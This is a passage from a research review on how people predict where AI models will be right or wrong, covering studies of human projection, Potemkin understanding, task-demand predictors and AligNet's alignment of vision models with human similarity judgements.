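A smaller experiment in the same paper compared trust in models with trust in people. Fifteen people gave 300 answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles with three objects, and language models answered as well. Other people then saw one answer and predicted whether the next would be right, without knowing whether a person or a model was answering. Human answerers were right more often than models when the predictors were confident of a right answer, and wrong more often when the predictors expected a mistake. The link between the predictors' confidence and success was less clear for models.

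This comparison used 585 human judgements instead of BERT's estimates. The result fits the idea that people generalize about machines using a rule that works for other people. Two kinds of question are too few to tell how general the result is.

### Evidence from newer systems

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. If a model gets nearly everything right, trusting its next answer is usually safe, whatever the person's reason for trusting it. The remaining mistakes could still be hard to predict, and people may check for them less often.

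In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI tool that generated diagrams, with errors planted in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the tool less. This supports the assumption that observed answers affect how much people use a model, as well as what they say they believe about it. However, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

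More capable models can be easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model to language models' decisions and used it to predict their decisions under new instructions and in new subject areas. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable models, with AUCs close to 1, and much less accurate for weaker ones. This is encouraging for overseers who can run such an analysis, but it doesn't show whether people can predict as well without one. The predictions also covered only which option a model would choose, not whether its answer would be correct.

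### Exams and Potemkin understanding

Examiners also generalize from a few answers. When a student answers some questions about haiku correctly, the examiner concludes that the student understands haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every poem, so one poem is enough to reveal it.

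An interpretation of a concept is a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept.

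The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A model might match f* on every keystone question and still be wrong elsewhere, in a way that no person would be. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding. For example, a model might define a haiku perfectly but miscount syllables whenever a line mentions an animal. No examiner would test for that, because no student makes that mistake. Passing an exam written for people therefore shows that a model understands a concept only if every way the model could misunderstand it is also a way a person could.

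To look for such cases, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even after a correct definition they failed on 40% of requests to produce an example and the same share of requests to edit one. They also got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong (a reported failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing).

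In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked about its own poem, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. Performance on further questions improved only modestly when the researchers required several correct yes-or-no answers as well as a correct definition.

A second, automated test had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its answers in a separate query. The grades disagreed with the answers in about 31% of cases, a failure rate of 0.62 on the scale where 1 means guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model can also approve its own wrong answers. But some disagreements may be slips that would disappear on a second attempt, so the test measures inconsistency more directly than it measures misunderstanding.

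The study's main gap is the lack of a human control group. The researchers give examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the same tasks to people who had supplied correct definitions. Plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. The results show that a correct definition poorly predicted whether these models could use the concept, but not how much better it predicts this for people, which the argument about exams depends on.

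Exam scores are still meaningful under this argument. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. It is doubtful that the score also predicts performance on a different kind of task, such as applying a concept when the exam only asked for its definition.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

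If people's guesses are unreliable, an overseer could ask the model whether it expects to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tried this and found that every model tested was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve.

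In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose measuring what each question demands and using the model's past performance to learn which demands it can meet.

1. Rate each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A further number records how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.
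2. Run the model on a large set of rated questions and record which it gets right.
3. Train a predictor for that model, which takes the 19 numbers for a question and returns the probability of success. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees.
4. Rate a new question on the same scales and give the ratings to the predictor.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

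The researchers also use the ratings to give each model an ability score on every scale, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They estimate the score by fitting a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with an average accuracy of 62% on the questions used. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3. Unlike an average, the score can also help explain a failure. If a model has an ability of 2 in logic and a question demands 4, logic is the likely reason it fails.

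Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 15 models against two other predictors, one that used word embeddings of the question and one that was a Llama model fine-tuned on the question's text. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the tested model gets right above one it gets wrong.

| Where the new questions come from | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
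| Tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 in every row, because it gives each question the same chance of success. The demand ratings predicted success better than the fine-tuned model only on unfamiliar material, where overseers most need help. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points between predicted and actual success on new benchmarks. The predictor based on word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, which shows that closeness in an embedding can mislead.

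These AUCs measure something different from BERT's 0.81 in the survey, because BERT predicted whether people would change their minds, while the demand ratings predicted whether a model would be right. An AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions. Microsoft's summary of the method, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks.

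Predictions lost the most accuracy for models trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That shortage is more serious now. The ADeLe Team, which develops the method and published it in *Nature* in 2026, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. The scales will need higher levels and new questions to stay useful.

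The study compared automated predictors only with each other, not with people, so it does not establish how much an overseer would gain by replacing human guesses with automated predictions. The method also treats two questions as similar if they make the same demands, so it would probably produce identical ratings, and therefore identical predictions, for the two football puzzles that Llama-2 handled differently. The calculus model would be difficult to predict too, because an ability score assumes that a model that can meet a high demand can usually meet a lower one. An overseer can use demand ratings to spot when a new kind of task is beyond a model, but still has to ask the model both of two near-identical questions to find out whether it treats them alike.

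## Judging AI by what people find difficult or reasonable

Most overseers have no demand ratings, but they know how hard a task would be for a person. The survey of 18,972 judgements suggested that people use this knowledge to judge models. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) tested the idea directly. It defines human projection as the assumption that whatever predicts a person's performance also predicts an AI system's. Projection can mislead when a system has "jagged" capabilities, meaning it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard.

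### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people judge a problem-solver much as exam designers do, by assuming that each solver has one level of ability, θ, and each task one level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

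Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 80% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs after one observation:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 38% |
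| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 53% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 15% |

This works well for people, since someone who can't add will rarely manage calculus. To apply it to AI, a person also needs to know which tasks are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people perceive as

λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. They derive the formula by supposing that a person starts from human difficulty and corrects it using a noisy impression of the AI's. The noisier the impression, the larger λ becomes. Someone who knows little about a model may therefore have good reason to rely on human difficulty, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is an error.

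Judging a model by what people find difficult misleads when δ_H and δ_A differ. If a model solves 66% of problems regardless of how hard people find them, its failure on an easy problem is no more informative than its failure on a hard one, but an observer who uses the table will lose much more confidence after the easy failure.

### Beliefs about ChatGPT's maths

In their first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong in an online test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so difficulty explained almost none of the variation in its success (R² = 0.002).

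The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low. Each extra percentage point of human difficulty lowered their estimates by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and about twice that for a person. But among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates for a person fell by 0.35 points, about the same as for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

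Next, each participant estimated the chance of success on one very hard problem, saw the answer to a different problem, and revised the estimate. The fitted results imply that seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one did. Seeing it fail a hard problem lowered the estimate about 5 points less than seeing it fail an easy one did.

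As Dreyfuss and Raux point out, similarity could explain the first of these effects without any appeal to ability. The problem in question was hard, so a success on another hard problem was also a success on a similar one. But similarity can't explain the second effect, because it would make failure on a hard problem more damaging, not less. The second effect is therefore better evidence for the ability model, although it is smaller.

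Participants' estimates explained 39% of the variation in people's success and only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This exaggerates the contrast, because people's success was averaged over dozens of adults on each problem, while ChatGPT's was a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict.

### How well human difficulty predicts AI errors

Some models differed from the one that showed no correlation in the maths experiment. On the same 414 problems, GPT-4's success rate fell slightly as the problems got harder for people. The success rate of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty.

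Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found a stronger link in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks, with 15 wordings for each kind of task. The models gave noticeably fewer correct answers as the tasks got harder for people.

However, models still made errors on easy tasks. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest tasks right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium or hard tasks. Only GPT-4's answers to easy science questions were nearly free of errors. Improving the models therefore did little to reduce errors on the tasks that overseers are least likely to check. The better models also declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers that seemed plausible, and people checking answers to difficult questions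 frequently missed these errors.

All of those models are now obsolete. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give examples of similar failures in later systems such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples are anecdotal, and newer models have since surpassed those systems too.

Recent studies still find that human difficulty is an imperfect guide to what models find difficult. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of maths problems and models' average accuracy. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), human and model accuracy correlated at 0.67 across 160 reasoning problems. People's accuracy was 85% on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved and 49% on problems that at least three quarters failed.

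Stronger models can also succeed where people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong, and the researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single reason. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses nationwide error rates from a South Korean exam, found that letting models use more computation to answer changes both how many problems they solve and which ones. An overseer who has learned a model's weak spots may therefore have to learn them again after its settings change.

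Models can also be unreliable at following simple instructions. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96% of the time, but its score fell to 88% on a measure of reliability across slightly varied prompts. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the score fell from 83% to 40%.

The link also depends on what "difficult" means. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of automated marking of short answers, found that disagreement among human markers on a question did not reliably predict that models would mark it badly. People often disagree because the marking scheme is vague, while models may struggle with children's spelling.

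An overseer also cannot rely on a model to estimate what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of question difficulty agreed more with each other than with students' results. The correlation with students' results was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

### Choosing which tasks to delegate

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that more experience with an AI system may not correct people's false beliefs about it if they keep projecting human difficulty onto it. A manager who uses AI only for hard tasks, and sees it beat people at them, infers that it has more ability than people and must be better at easy tasks too. The manager then starts using it for everything. If the AI does worse than people at the tasks it handles, the manager stops using it altogether. With full projection, the manager never settles on using AI for just one kind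 of task, even when that would be best. A manager who never uses AI can also continue that way indefinitely, because they get no evidence that could correct a low opinion of it.

To test this, they used grade-school problems, of which people solved 78%, and high-school problems, of which people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both. Participants practised on 60 problems, choosing a person or the AI for each and then seeing whether their choice succeeded. They finally assigned ten problems of each kind. The success rates imply the following results:

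| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for high-school problems only | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for grade-school problems only | 8.9 |

One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used the same AI, but the researchers called it a black box and described it without human language. In the Morgan group, 34% used AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

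These figures come from the second of two samples, which had only 117 people. In the first, which had 309, the black box also reduced the use of AI for everything but did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. The correction was sensible, but the improvement in choices needs to be replicated because it appeared only after the change.

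General optimism about Morgan could also explain part of the difference. By the end of practice, the Morgan group's average estimate of the AI's success was 71% on grade-school problems and 70% on high-school ones, compared with 61% and 65% in the black-box group. On average, both groups had largely learned that the AI did no worse on problems people find harder, but the Morgan group thought it was better overall. The effect on over-adoption remained when the researchers controlled for participants' initial beliefs, but they don't report controlling for beliefs after practice.

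The loss was also modest in this experiment. Using AI for everything gave about 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20 than the best choice, but 3.1 more than using people for everything. The loss would be larger if the AI did much worse than people on the easy tasks.

### A chatbot that matches questions by similarity

Dreyfuss and Raux's third experiment tests textual similarity directly. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, has a collection of prepared questions with answers that the site's staff have checked. When a parent asks a question, Dewey compares it with every prepared question, using a customized form of cosine similarity between embeddings. If the best match scores above 0.51, Dewey shows the answer to that prepared question. When Dewey makes a mistake, it has therefore usually given a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask.

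Some of these mistakes seem more reasonable to people than others. Dreyfuss and Raux define the reasonableness of an answer a as

r = max S(a, a′)

where a′ ranges over all the useful answers to the question and S is similarity as people judge it. In practice, they asked parents how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way.

The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations by hand. They looked for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and both had received useless answers, one of them more reasonable than the other. Five pairs met their criteria. These are three of them, with the parents' median ratings of reasonableness in brackets:

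| What both users wanted to know | Topic of the less reasonable answer | Topic of the more reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which car seat to buy | Baby food brands (0.5%) | Where to install a car seat (13%) |
| Whether chicken salad is safe in pregnancy | Chicken liver (3%) | Salad greens (23%) |
| How soon after a birth it is safe to get pregnant | Timing of ovulation (12%) | When to resume sex (24.5%) |

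The car-seat pair shows mismatches between human and model similarity in both directions. "What's the best car seat to buy?" and "Which is the best car seat" mean the same to a parent, but Dewey matched them to different prepared questions. It also matched the first to a question about baby food, which few parents would find similar. Dewey chooses the answer with the highest similarity score, so its measure of similarity explains these errors more clearly than low average accuracy does. However, the company behind Dewey did not disclose the exact formula, and five selected pairs can't show how common such errors are.

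In the main experiment, 905 parents and prospective parents each saw five real conversations, the first three with useful answers and the last two with useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were the more reasonable ones in their pairs, and for the other group they were the less reasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it.

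Both groups lost confidence after the useless answers. The group that saw the less reasonable errors had an 80% larger drop in estimated accuracy and a 75% larger drop in trust. After just the first useless answer, this group's estimate of Dewey's accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of more than 500 parenting articles. Among those who had seen the less reasonable errors, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. This difference in use is fragile because it is roughly 6 people against 15.

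The paired answers were not perfectly matched on usefulness, although Dreyfuss and Raux describe them as equally useless. The median usefulness ratings were the same within each pair, but the less reasonable answer had a lower mean rating in all five. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 26 raters for each answer, real differences could easily have gone undetected. Dreyfuss and Raux also controlled for usefulness when they analysed the choice of link, and the gap remained at about 9 percentage points.

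Here, the mismatch leads to too little trust. Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, and parents rated a large majority of its answers highly useful. A strange error from a human adviser would suggest incompetence, but from Dewey it meant only that the chatbot had used its similarity score to select the wrong question.

An overseer who wants to prevent harm may have more reason to worry about errors that look reasonable, because users are less likely to notice them. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice the mistake at once. But the more reasonable answer about chicken salad begins "Absolutely" and then praises leafy greens, so a pregnant user could mistake it for permission to eat chicken salad.

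### When easy errors did not reduce use more

Before running their experiment with the diagram tool, Anthis and colleagues also registered a prediction that errors on easy tasks would put people off more. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, with the planted errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price determined whether a bid was high enough, so it made sense for participants to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. For example, someone who expected a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

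Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who saw errors on easy tasks bid 23 cents on average and those who saw errors on hard tasks bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a standard error of about 1 cent, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as 3 cents, about the same as the drop from one error to three.

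Some other results fit human projection better. In a questionnaire, participants' views of how useful AI is to them changed significantly less favourably after easy-task errors than after hard-task errors. Anthis and colleagues also report an exploratory finding about people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Human projection may therefore affect what people believe about a system more than what they will pay to use it.

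Average bids might also hide learning. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex, so someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple ones could bid less for those and more for the others, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of an error pattern. *Alignment* is how well the pattern matches what the user already expects, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about where the system works. Alignment makes clarity easier because users need fewer observations to confirm what they expected. But an unexpected pattern can become clear if it is easy to notice or if users have enough experience with it. For example, people know exactly what to use a calculator for, even though it is nothing like a person.

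Errors on easy tasks fit people's expectations less well, but both error patterns were probably about equally clear. The researchers had presented the demonstrations roughly in order of difficulty, partly to make patterns easier to detect. They suggest a further experiment in which errors depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the diagram's labels, and expect such errors to reduce use of the AI more than errors on easy tasks do. The clarity of the pattern remains a plausible explanation, since the original experiment did not test it.

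The delegation experiment offers some indirect support. Participants saw which kind of problem they were assigning, and the black-box framing improved their final choices only in the sample with clear school-level labels. Similarly, a hospital may be able to use a chatbot that fails on all questions about children's doses, once staff know this. If the failures depend on small differences in wording, staff will find it much harder to learn when to check the chatbot's answers.

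### Finding out where a model is reliable

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* uses a bridge to show why this knowledge matters. The pylons are tasks the model can answer correctly. It has to interpolate between them, which is riskier over longer gaps. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so the average gap is 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres would accept the bridge if they went by the simple average, but reject it if they weighted by distance.

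The formal model places tasks along a line and scatters the points the AI knows at random, with an average density of λ (no relation to the λ of human projection). The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ, because longer gaps contain more tasks. Shepard's berry calculation gives more weight to long intervals for the same reason. For a task between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is

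σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. Averaged over all tasks, it is 1/(3λ).

Making the model larger or training it better is like adding pylons. If the number of pylons doubles, the gaps in the example shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer gaps. Similarly, the model's average error falls, but its performance stays just as uneven in relative terms. This assumes that new knowledge arrives at random, and developers who deliberately fill the largest gaps could make performance more even.

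Using the AI on a task x is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the expected error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error. Not using it is worth 0. A user who can't tell where the gaps are has to accept or reject the AI for all tasks, and should accept it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who knows the expected error on each task can use the AI only where that error is below q. When q is exactly 1/(3λ), using the AI for everything is worth nothing on average, but this informed user still gets about a third of the value of a perfect AI, according to the paper's formula. Knowing where a model works can therefore be valuable even when the model is not good enough to use everywhere.

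In practice, users have to learn this from experience, and the paper shows that they learn slowly when tasks vary in many ways or reliability changes sharply between neighbouring tasks. Their speed also depends on which similarities between tasks they can use. The paper's model puts all tasks on a single line where nearby tasks have related answers, but overseers have to arrange the tasks themselves. If their arrangement differs from the AI's, the AI's reliable regions will look to them like scattered points, and each test will reveal little about the tasks that seem most similar to the one tested.

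## Photographs: choosing the odd one out of three

Photographs are a convenient way to compare how people and models arrange cases, because people can judge them in seconds.

### How the task works

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. The remaining two are the pair the person finds most alike. Nobody has to rate similarity numerically, so it doesn't matter whether people would use a rating scale in the same way.

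Researchers determine a model's choice by calculating the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of images. The image left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. In the Google DeepMind article *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat because their embeddings depend more on superficial features such as texture and background colour. If a model's cosine similarities were 0.7 for the fox and starfish, 0.6 for the fox and cat, and 0.5 for the starfish and cat, the cat would be the odd one out.

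Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human one. Guessing gives 33%. The usual test data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, for which 5,301 people made 1.46 million choices. A perfect score is impossible because people disagree about triplets with no obvious odd one out, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers who collected the data had 25 people judge each of 1,000 triplets, and estimated from these judgments that even the best possible predictor would match an individual's choice only about 67% of the time.

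### What makes a model's choices more human

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of vision models on this task. Odd-one-out accuracy was almost unrelated (r = 0.099) to accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of naming the object in a photograph, and was also unrelated to the number of parameters. Models with different architectures scored about the same when they had the same training objective, the quantity that training is designed to improve.

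The training objective made a large difference, even among networks of identical design. For example, some networks learn without labels, by giving similar embeddings to two altered copies of one photograph. The ones that also learned to give different photographs dissimilar embeddings agreed with people more, although they did worse on ImageNet. Models also agreed with people more when they were trained on images with captions, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet.

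The researchers then fitted a linear transformation to each model's embeddings, using human choices about some objects and testing on others. This raised accuracy substantially and improved agreement with two sets of judgements from a different task, in which people arranged pictures on a screen. The models trained on captions or on very large collections all reached between 60% and 61.5% accuracy. The caption models were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the remaining gap to 67%.

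On triplets where people's choices were very consistent, models trained on captions or very large collections made almost no errors, even without the transformation, while models trained only on ImageNet still made many. Much of the better models' disagreement with people was therefore on triplets where people also disagree with each other, so the remaining gap matters less than it may seem.

### AligNet: training on human similarity judgements

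AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, changes a model's own weights instead of transforming its embeddings afterwards. The preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gives the procedure in detail:

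1. **Fit a teacher to human judgements.** The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with text, and froze its weights. They fitted a transformation x′ = Wx + b to the THINGS choices, using an estimate of how people would divide among the three options instead of a single right answer. A penalty kept the transformation simple, so that images that were already close neighbours stayed close. Odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling that this study put at 66.7%.
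2. **Have the teacher label new triplets.** They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters by their transformed embeddings. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to find each pair the most similar.
3. **Fine-tune other models on the labels.** They adjusted the weights of each "student" model until its probabilities resembled the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

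If the similarity of images i and j is S_ij, the probability that they form the closest pair is

p_ij = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose the teacher gives the fox and cat a similarity of 2, the fox and starfish 1, and the cat and starfish 0. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. The student's error on this triplet is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. A student that gives all three pairs the same similarity has an error of 0.27, and the error falls to 0 when its probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore learns both which image to reject and how close the decision was.

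The teacher is necessary because THINGS has millions of judgements but few images. Students fine-tuned directly on the human choices overfitted. They nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example, and they agreed with people less than students trained on the teacher's labels did.

### Agreement at different levels

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of judgements they collected from 473 people. It covers three kinds of triplet, and five people judged each triplet. The table gives the range of odd-one-out accuracy across seven student models. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that answered a written question about the images and had no AligNet training.

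| Triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61% | 62% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 61% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 90% | 89% |

Before AligNet, one of the students, a large image classifier called ViT-L, agreed with people on 94% of triplets with two images from the same category but on only 35% of those with three different categories, little better than guessing. Someone who had only tested whether it could tell dogs from cars would have had no reason to suspect that it grouped broader categories so differently from people. A smaller version of the classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet, it placed them closer to other animals.

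In two rows of the table, the students agree with people more than people agree with each other. This is possible because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored a model against the majority choice of the five people who saw a triplet, but scored each person against the majority of the other four. Suppose three people reject the canoe, one the dog and one the horse. A model that rejects the canoe scores 100%, but only three of the five people match the majority of the others, so human agreement is 60%. A model can therefore score higher than people by learning what most people choose without learning any individual's quirks.

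A model that always chose as the majority did would score 100% on this test, so human agreement is not a ceiling. The best student still disagreed with the majority on 31% of triplets with three different categories. Some of that disagreement is noise, since five other people might have produced a different majority.

AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On triplets of images from three different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before fine-tuning to about 0.5 afterwards. This could help an overseer identify cases where people would hesitate, but hesitation over which image is the odd one out does not necessarily indicate a risk of error on another task.

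### Effects on other tasks

A model harms no user by choosing the wrong photograph as the odd one out of three. It matters more for oversight whether agreeing with people about similarity makes a model behave more predictably on new cases.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with one-shot classification, in which a simple classifier built on the model's embeddings is trained on one labelled photograph per category and then sorts new ones. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also used BREEDS, four benchmarks for distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from those in training. For example, a classifier might be trained to recognize dogs from photographs of Dalmatians and schnauzers, then tested on poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every model on all four. Overseers face a similar problem, because people who have seen a system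 recognize some breeds will expect it to recognize others.

Human judgements may account for only part of the benefit. In a control experiment, the researchers trained students on labels from the same teacher without first fitting it to human choices. These students gained most of the improvement in one-shot classification, so much of the benefit came from copying a strong model. Fitting the teacher to human choices added a small but consistent gain, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger student, AligNet had little effect on harder versions of ImageNet or even made results worse.

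### Models that reproduce human similarity without special training

Some models already reproduce human similarity judgments well in a narrow domain. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that take both images and text to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. From the ratings they built a map with eight dimensions and rotated it to match one built from human ratings. GPT-4o's dimensions matched the human ones closely for lightness (r = 0.93) and shininess (0.91), but poorly for red or green hue (0.32). With ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the ratings did contain information about hue.

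The map from GPT-4o's ratings was even better than the map from human ratings at predicting how people classified rocks. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so GPT-4o may have done better because its answers, like those of the AligNet students, had less random variation than individual people's. This is good evidence that a model can report human-like similarities when asked, although it may not rely on them when it answers other questions.

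### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives each image one fixed place, but human similarity judgements depend on context, as in Tversky's question about Austria. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, April 2026) added context to the comparison. One of its triplets is a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. People who were shown a picture of a deer as context picked the canoe.

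The method calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

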